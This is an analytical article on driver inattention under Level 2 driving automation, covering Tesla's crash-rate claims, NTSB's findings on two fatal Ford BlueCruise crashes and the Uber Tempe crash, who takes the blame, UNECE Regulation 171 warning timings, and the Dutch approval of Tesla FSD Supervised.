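The studies of instrumented cars are too small to show how often drivers fall asleep. Suppose it happens once in every 100,000 miles. A study the size of the Tesla one, which covered about 12,000 miles, would then have roughly a 1 in 9 chance of recording a single case. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025, which at that rate would mean about 20,000 cases. A reliable estimate would need cabin recordings from a random sample of those trips, checked by someone who did not rely on the car's own system for detecting sleep.

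### Do better systems make lapses safer or longer?

Popa reports that one owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This makes some sense, because a given lapse is less dangerous when the car fails less often. But if drivers respond to a better car by looking away for longer, they lose some of the added safety.

In the earlier worked example, lengthening the alternating spells of looking away and watching from 5 to 10 seconds each raised the share of silent failures missed from 15% to 32.5%. If a better system leads a driver to make that change, the system must fail 54% less often to keep the number of missed failures the same. If the driver falls asleep and misses every failure, the system must fail 85% less often.

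A sufficiently reliable car could meet even that condition, so both arguments can be right. But a sleeping driver is still less safe than an attentive driver in the same car. Improvements to the car should mean fewer crashes from a given lapse, but they justify permitting longer lapses only if serious failures are very rare.

Some evidence suggests that drivers relax as systems improve. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, drivers described growing complacent with Autopilot, including one stretch of 44 miles without looking up. The study found no such complacency with the test version of Full Self-Driving. That version's mistakes may have kept people watching, as varying reliability did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. The Volvo results are less clear, since group B had better automatic steering than group A but didn't use the system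 more.

Crash rates would be better evidence than behaviour, and Tesla has published the most favourable ones. In *Article 39*, it reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. If owners switch the software on when driving is easy, the easier conditions would explain some of the difference.

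Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla, in its public safety claims, had compared its cars with the much older average car on US roads, and its own airbag crashes with a broader category of federal crash data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids the first problem. Two other objections may still apply. In its public figures, Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if the software was on within the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.

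Even a perfectly measured crash rate would measure how the car and its driver perform together. Tesla credits its results to the software, the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps drivers engaged. A low rate could mean that the software rarely fails or that drivers catch most of its failures, and looking away would be safer only in the first case.

Independent data do not distinguish between these explanations either. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems but not the miles driven, as the senators point out, so it cannot calculate a crash rate. In 2020, IIHS reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a clear safety benefit from adding automatic steering to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Longer lapses in attention might have offset a benefit from the steering, or the steering might have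 prevented few crashes.

Separating the two would require crash rates for attentive and inattentive drivers using the same version of the software, and then the same comparison for a better version. Tesla is in a good position to produce these rates because its cars record both collisions and attention warnings. It could start by publishing how often drivers crash within a minute of a warning and how often they crash at other times, on the same kinds of road.

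## Crash investigations of inattentive overseers

Investigators have reconstructed a few crashes closely enough to see what the driver was doing in the last seconds, but nobody has published separate crash rates for attentive and inattentive drivers. The most detailed reconstructions come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two collisions in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, killing three people in total.

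Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a hands-free mode that works only on motorways Ford has approved and mapped. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings become more insistent and the car eventually brakes.

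### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph (120 km/h), 5 mph over the limit. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, and NTSB could not establish why. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit.

The road was straight, dry and lit. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's records give this sequence for its own driver:

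| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warns the driver, with a chime, to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda comes into the driver's line of sight |
| 8 | The car gives the same warning again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | The driver looks at the centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looks at the screen |
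| 0.2 to 0 | He looks at the road |

Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The second warning came when the Honda was about 270 metres away. The driver must have looked up, because the car did not go on to stronger warnings, but he then went back to the screen. A warning can make someone look at the road, but too briefly to see what is there.

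Each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines allow for a single glance, but his looks at the road in between were too short. The earlier formula for silent failures assumes that an overseer who looks back notices the failure at once, and nobody can count on that in 0.4 seconds. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that NTSB cites, people who briefly saw road scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard, missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has just as little reason to expect a stopped car.

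The car's monitoring system relied on the same assumption as the formula. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds reset its five-second timer, so it classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96% of the time, without getting a warning.

The car was unlikely to stop on its own. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors had already detected that vehicle moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the system was not designed to avoid crashes but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in theory work at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect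 the current generation to respond in such conditions. Ford could therefore predict this silent failure, but a driver who had read the whole manual might still have expected the car to slow down.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both of the other drivers, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

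The Ford had warned its driver 26 seconds earlier, after she had looked away for at least five seconds. Within three seconds, the camera recorded her eyes as back on the road. She did not brake or steer, although the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and the system classed her as attentive with high confidence.

One photograph, taken by the camera two seconds before impact, helps explain why. She was sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

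They tested the explanation by putting someone in the same model of car, in the same posture, with a phone on top of the wheel. Whenever the person looked at the phone, the system recorded them as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the road.

Alcohol played a large part in this crash. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. The camera could not have detected the driver's impairment, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. Another Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it doesn't help when BlueCruise is on.

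It is harder to say what an attentive driver would have achieved here than in San Antonio. The road's shape allowed a view of at least 160 metres, or about five seconds at 72 mph. A driver who had all five seconds, took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could just about have stopped. But another car ahead in the same lane may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved round them shortly before the crash. With three seconds' view, only swerving would have helped, and the driver of the car ahead lost control after swerving and hit the barriers.

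The Ford's driving-data module kept only the last two seconds before the crash, so NTSB could not tell how long the driver had a clear view of the cars. It concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin avoiding them. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds, and the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to work. In the actual crash, the sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence.

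### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond, due partly to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate at that speed. Drivers could use BlueCruise without turning on the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the local limit. Even with the feature on, they could set the car to go 20 mph over the limit.

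NTSB asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring systems that do three things the Fords could not: warn drivers who keep taking short looks away, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and time warnings to keep looks away as short as possible. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to limit speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds.

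The first of these changes would probably have produced an earlier or more persistent warning in San Antonio. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers who have looked away for a total of 10 seconds in a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. But he had already received two warnings, and there is no evidence in the record that a third would have worked better. Distinguishing a look at a phone from a look at the road might have made more difference in Philadelphia, where the driver may have held her phone on the wheel because it set off no warnings there.

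NTSB (2026) sent these recommendations in letters on 14 April and requested replies within 90 days. In Ford's first response, before that deadline, a spokesperson said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to ArcaMax. Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration".

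Both claims need qualifying. NTSB's criticism was that BlueCruise worked as Ford had designed it, so the absence of defects does not answer it. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver in San Antonio, although nobody took a blood sample, and NTSB ruled out alcohol as a factor. The drunk driver in that crash was in the stationary car. According to Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford made the narrower point that the Ford driver was impaired in one of the two crashes. NHTSA told Reuters that it had three BlueCruise investigations under way.

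Drunk drivers may be a wider problem for Level 2 systems. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, believes that people buy these systems planning to use them to get home drunk, according to Funk (2026) in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*. Koopman gave no figures, and one crash cannot show how common this is. A camera that accepts open eyes pointing forwards will not stop anyone who tries it.

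Better automatic braking would help whatever state the driver is in. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, even at night, and at least to start braking at up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculated that if the Ford in the San Antonio crash had started braking where a car at 62 mph would need to, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 75. One study of crash data estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at roughly 76% at 75 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Automatic braking follows Bainbridge's recommendation to automate the response to failures that unfold in seconds.

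### From wheel sensors to cameras

The Fords' cameras were a response to earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time measured the driver's attention by the force on the steering wheel. In 2016, a Model S near Williston, Florida, drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%.

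In 2018, a Model X in Mountain View, California, steered itself out of its lane and into a concrete barrier while the driver had a game running on his phone. In 2019, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a crossing lorry, much as in Williston. Its driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier, so a fatal lapse does not require long exposure to automation.

The NTSB found inattention and overreliance in all three crashes. After Williston, it asked six manufacturers to find a better measure of attention than force on the steering wheel, and to stop their systems from running on roads they were not designed for. Ford's BlueCruise did both in its hands-free mode, and the NTSB credited Ford for this. A system confined to motorways is very unlikely to meet a lorry crossing its path.

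Cameras also improved the evidence. In Williston, investigators could determine how rarely the driver had touched the wheel but not where he was looking, while in San Antonio they could time each glance to a fifth of a second. The camera could detect whether a driver seemed to be looking at the road, which the wheel sensor could not, but it could not detect whether the driver had seen anything. Both Ford drivers were passing their car's attention check when they crashed.

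### Why these cases cannot give a crash rate

Crash reports are good evidence of how oversight fails and which safeguards were missing. One well-documented case can prove that a 0.2-second glance resets a timer, but not how often that matters.

The NTSB found an inattentive driver in every Level 2 crash it investigated, but we can't tell from this how much inattention raises the risk. Thousands of drivers may have had the same pattern of glances as the San Antonio driver that evening and arrived safely. Measuring the risk requires a comparison with uneventful driving, as in the 100-Car Study. Crash files also leave out nearly all the cases in which an attentive driver avoided a crash. The driver who changed lanes to avoid the Honda appears in the San Antonio report only because the Ford driver then hit it.

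NHTSA's much larger collection of crash reports has a similar weakness. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of this gap probably comes from how the companies learn of incidents. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that the cars sent automatically, but the data Ford collected did not include whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB. Funk reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs NTSB, said it was unfair to conclude from the counts that Tesla's system was worse.

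Comparisons of whole fleets can show whether partial automation lowers crash rates, which case reports cannot. NTSB cites a study by Cicchino at IIHS that compared older Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The study covers systems from 2013 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones. It also counts cars that had the feature, whether or not it was on.

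### A paid overseer in Tempe

One might expect a professional to watch more carefully than a car owner. The best-known test of this is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Uber was developing software to drive the car without human help, and paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and intervene when the software went wrong.

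The NTSB found in its 2019 report on the crash that Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a phone. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it, when the car was about 20 metres from Herzberg and too close to stop. Police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching.

The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, slightly after Vasquez looked down. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to leave emergency braking to the operator and to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during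 that second, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had also removed several other protections:

- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have avoided 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the rest.
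- About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had dealt with the computer, and was also someone who would notice if the first stopped watching.
- It had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings.

Under the earlier condition, this system could work only if its operator almost never looked away for more than two or three seconds. Uber asked one person to do that alone, on a repetitive route, for a whole shift. Given the vigilance decrement, even a conscientious operator would probably have missed some failures, but looking down for a third of the drive is a much larger lapse.

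NTSB divided the causes similarly. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing causes were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, which NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber later went back to two operators, began monitoring them in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on.

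### Who takes the blame

The courts did not divide blame as the NTSB did. In 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was checking work messages. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Philadelphia criminal case is also against the driver, whom prosecutors charged with homicide while driving under the influence. In April 2026 the case had no trial date, according to Funk.

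*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts centred on the operators' errors, although the machinery had given them confusing information and left them to sort out a failure at its worst moment. Elish argues that responsibility tends to stay with the human operator even when much of the control has moved to the machine.

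The Tempe crash only partly fits her argument. Vasquez was the only person criminally charged, although she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the missing colleague. But she was not powerless, since she had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch. A better version of the argument is that Vasquez was responsible for whether she looked at the phone, but Uber controlled what would happen when an operator looked away.

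The usual reply is that overseers know what they are accepting. Vasquez took a paid job that consisted of watching. Ford tells drivers in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road "at all times". The San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and NTSB judged that he understood the system. Drivers would also have less reason to watch if they could pass all the blame to the manufacturer.

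This reply is convincing when someone chooses to play a game or drive drunk, but weaker when the driver agreed to something that people cannot do reliably, or did not know what they were agreeing to. Ford's manual did not tell drivers that the cruise control would ignore a stopped car at 75 mph. Funk writes that at the NTSB's hearing, Homendy showed a Ford advertisement in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Some overseers may be unable to do the job at all. Tesla has promoted Full Self-Driving with a video of a 93-year-old owner, and a trial lawyer told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it.

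Consent also requires enough time to act. NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights under Full Self-Driving, and one of its questions is whether drivers had a warning or adequate time to respond. If they did not, it makes little sense to blame them for failing to stop. Even when drivers do consent, the people they hit, such as Herzberg and the man who stopped to help the Prius driver, have not agreed to any arrangement about who should be watching.

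A civil jury can divide fault in a way a criminal court cannot. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida went through a stop sign and a red light at 62 mph while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% with the driver, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

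The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and had let it run on roads it was not designed for. NTSB had identified the second fault after Williston. Tesla replied that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The jury gave no reasons for its percentages, so they do not measure how much each party caused. The verdict does show that jurors can hold a driver mostly at fault and still punish the manufacturer, contrary to what Elish's argument would suggest.

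The verdict may not stand. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the limit were based on Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

Whether investigators blame the manufacturer also depends on whether they can read the car's records. In both Ford crashes, investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera's supplier to retrieve the data. Without that help, NTSB says, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Each crash would then have looked to the police like an ordinary rear-end collision involving an inattentive driver, and they would have had no reason to ask about the car. NTSB had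 been asking for common standards for such data since 2017. In 2026 it asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to record whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and which of its parts had failed.

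## Rules for drivers who must keep watching

No US federal rule set how soon Ford's BlueCruise had to warn a driver who looked away. In Europe, UN Regulation No 171 sets the timing of the first warning and each later one for Level 2 cars. The original text took effect in September 2024, and later amendments let the car do more without changing the driver's duty to watch.

### A timetable of warnings

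| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Ask again, more strongly | 289 m |
| 13 s | Order the driver to take control | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin its own response to an absent driver | 650 m |

These are the latest times that UNECE allows at speeds above 10 km/h. The first request must add a sound or vibration to the visual signal, unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen it. The Autopilot reminders in Mueller and colleagues' study, by contrast, began silently. The stronger request must come within 3 seconds of the first, and the order to take control within 5 seconds of the stronger request. The car's own response must begin within 10 seconds of the stronger request. Including the 5 seconds allowed before the first request, the longest possible sequence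 is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds.

The response, which the regulation calls a risk mitigation function, stops the car. If the car braked gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 130 km/h would take another 12 seconds and about 220 metres. Altogether it would travel almost 900 metres with nobody watching. On a motorway, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane, where that is safe.

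The eighteen-second limit applies to the manufacturer and doesn't entitle drivers to look away for that long. A car may warn sooner, skip stages or go straight to the order to take control. The regulation sets no requirements for drivers, whose duties come from national traffic law. A driver who crashes after four seconds on the phone can't argue in defence that the car hadn't yet warned them.

The time limits are looser for hands. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel once their hands have been off it for more than 5 seconds, but it may wait another 5 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver does not respond, the car must make a stronger request within 10 seconds and begin to stop within 10 more. Under the original text, a driver who watched the road without touching the wheel could go 30 seconds, or nearly 1.1 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began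 to stop. Giving eyes priority over hands is consistent with the test-track evidence, in which requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to crashes.

### What counts as looking back

The sequence ends when the driver looks back at something relevant to driving. The look must be long enough for the situation and last at least 0.2 seconds. The Ford's timer in San Antonio had the same minimum, so a car that applied only this minimum would also have accepted that driver's 0.4-second looks at the road.

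UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road or by issuing a request at once. But unlike Euro NCAP, it doesn't specify how much looking away in total is too much. The approval authority has to judge each manufacturer's method, so two approved cars could treat the same driver very differently.

The lockout is also lenient. Manufacturers must be able to disable the system until the car is next started, but the regulation requires them to do so only when the car has begun to stop itself more than once. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 17 seconds and always looked back just before the deadline would never trigger the required lockout, although a manufacturer may choose to lock them out sooner.

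UNECE defines a disengaged driver as one who currently can't perceive, plan, decide or intervene safely. It requires monitoring of the driver's hands, eyes and head position, but acknowledges in the introduction to its rules that such monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. The car must also have a further check, such as one for drowsiness, for when the driver gives no input for a long time. None of these checks would detect that a driver's mind is wandering. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based campaign group, makes the same objection in its *Briefing* on the UNECE talks, and says that people's minds are more likely to wander if they believe the car is driving well enough without them.

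### Is five seconds too long?

UNECE's introduction gives no reason for choosing five seconds. For drivers who are steering, the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 requires a distraction warning after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A proposed UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, would build on the EU's version. The EU rules and Regulation 171 define looking away differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that on a motorway the EU requires a warning 1.5 seconds sooner for a driver who is steering than Regulation 171 does for one whose car is steering.

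There is a reason for that order, because a car that steers and slows down by itself reduces the most common dangers of a long glance. The earlier formula for silent failures can test the limit against the failures that remain. If the driver again needs 2.5 seconds to respond after looking back, the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm must be at least the length of the look plus 2.5 seconds:

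| Longest look away | Time needed between first sign and harm | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s (NHTSA's guideline for one glance) | 4.5 s | 163 m |
| 3.5 s (EU distraction warning) | 6 s | 217 m |
| 5 s (Regulation 171) | 7.5 s | 271 m |

In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was in the driver's line of sight for 12 seconds, so the driver could have looked away once for five seconds and still had plenty of time to respond. The problem was the quality of the driver's looks back at the road. In Philadelphia, a driver could have had as little as five seconds to see the hazard. Someone who alternates five seconds of looking away with five seconds of watching would respond too late to 25% of hazards that give five seconds' notice. Cutting each look away to 3.5 seconds would lower that to 12%, and cutting it to 2 seconds would lower it to zero. On the test track, the obstacle appeared about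 three seconds ahead, so a driver could look away for only half a second and still respond in time, which is too short for any practical limit on glances.

Five seconds is also longer than drivers choose for themselves. The longest blind periods in Kircher and colleagues' motorway experiment were 3.5 to 4 seconds. Those drivers steered by hand, as did nearly everyone in the studies linking two-second glances to crashes, so neither finding proves that five seconds is dangerous under partial automation. But drivers also need time to react to the warning, so they will often look away for longer than five seconds.

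A shorter limit would trigger more warnings that seem pointless on an empty road, and drivers learn to distrust such warnings. One compromise would be to vary the limit with speed, as the EU's distraction rule does. Regulation 171 allows five seconds both at 30 km/h, when the car covers 42 metres in that time, and at 130 km/h, when it covers 181 metres. Five seconds is defensible as a backstop for drivers who have stopped watching altogether, but it is longer than a watcher can safely look away on a motorway.

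### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The original regulation left numbered sections blank for rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres the car starts by itself. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, allows both. According to *UN R171* (2024), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules, the series has been adopted and lets cars omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A draft from March 2026, summarised in another GlobalAutoRegs entry, *UN R171* (2026), would define a "highway-like road" and revise the rules for omitting these requests on such roads.

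Brief lapses matter more when the system initiates a manoeuvre. Under UNECE's original text, a car should, where possible, notify the driver at least 3 seconds before such a manoeuvre. A driver could look away for all 3 seconds without triggering a warning. The car may not start the manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged, but if it applied only the minimum standard, looking at the road for a fifth of a second would be enough to let it proceed.

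According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the 02 series goes further by covering system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways, including while the car is not issuing hands-on requests, and by strengthening driver monitoring. GRVA, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to WP.29, the forum that votes on UN vehicle rules, for a decision in June. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal, dated 14 April, as under formal review, with no vote recorded. A United Nations (2025) notice on earlier amendments to the regulation refers to a six-month period after governments are notified, so even with approval in June, the 02 series could hardly have come into force before the end of 2026.

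Norway's representative welcomed the draft's better monitoring but said that more hands-free driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The worry is reasonable. A driver whose Level 2 car changes lanes and turns at junctions by itself has an experience much like that of a fallback user in a Level 3 car, but only the Level 3 car has to catch its own serious errors and ask for help in time. The similarity makes it easier for the Level 2 driver to assume that their car has the same safeguard.

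China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the last one. That reply explains the sequence but doesn't say whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough. GRVA's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation, and by May the drafting group was asking for feedback on how the existing rules had worked in practice.

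Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that both features should be prohibited at Level 2 for as long as scientists disagree about their safety. The evidence supports some caution about hands-off driving, because drivers who had let go of the wheel recovered less well from a steering fault in the experiment that ISO cites. The evidence that holding the wheel keeps people attentive is weaker. A ban would remove any benefit from a car that changes lanes better than its driver, though nobody has yet measured that benefit well.

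### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Europe's largest test of these rules is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than 18 months. The system did not fit the existing rules, so the approval relies on Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows an exemption for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. Ford's BlueCruise had already reached European motorways through the same kind of exemption. ETSC (2024) had objected to such exemptions for hands-free driving when an EU committee was about to vote on them.

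According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, Tesla's system differs from others because the driver doesn't have to take a continuous physical part in the driving, on motorways or elsewhere. The car can also adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is unclear. Other exemptions were necessary because the existing rules assume that steering and speed are separate functions, while Tesla's software is a single system.

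The written conditions on attention are strict. RDW says that sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands available to take the wheel at once, although the driver need not be holding it. Reading a newspaper, RDW says, is neither permitted nor possible. A driver who seems inattentive gets signals and has to show that they are paying attention. If the inattention keeps recurring, the system becomes unavailable for a time. Popa reports that drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on.

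RDW's explanation gives no times in seconds and doesn't describe how a car can detect that a hand is available. Six days after the approval, Mütze asked in ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) whether one hand was enough and how the system responded to a driver holding a phone. A hand holding a phone may be slow to reach the wheel even from a few centimetres away. In the takeover experiments, occupied hands delayed people more than occupied eyes did.

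Mütze also asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. RDW answered in June, after a parliamentary debate. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. RDW compared those data with data from recent Teslas without the system that met European safety rules, which is the right comparison for Mütze's question. But it did not publish the results, and it says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can disclose. In April RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, but in June it called the system only "at least as safe".

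RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any relevant incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but if "relevant" means a serious crash, a clean record over that distance is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 8 million kilometres. The distance also averages only 600 kilometres per car, so most owners had little time to grow complacent. The Volvo drivers in Reagan and colleagues' study tended to become more distracted after two weeks of use. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should help to show whether Dutch Tesla drivers do the same.

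Traficom's doubts in June were about what the driver could do after noticing a mistake. The agency's specialist, Jukka Juhola, said the driver's monitoring and intervention were the system's "primary means of risk management". The car may make sudden mistakes, and in some situations it reacts faster than a person can, so the driver has to anticipate errors as well as respond to them. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, perhaps while it is turning. All of this lengthens the driver's response time, and so reduces how long they could look away and still correct a failure the system didn't warn them about.

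Speed has the same effect. Traficom found that drivers could set the car to go up to 50% over the detected limit, although Regulation 171's original text forbids a default setting above the limit. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, a car going 120 km/h travels 167 metres during a five-second look away, compared with 111 metres at the limit. Tesla agreed in September to a margin of up to 10%, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, but the Belgian group Johanna.be recorded speeds up to 50% over the limit.

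Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for a common decision. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so by September. Finland followed on 10 November, despite its earlier doubts (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). With Italy's decision later that month, 12 of the 27 member states allowed the system, including the Netherlands, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Latvia and Slovakia.

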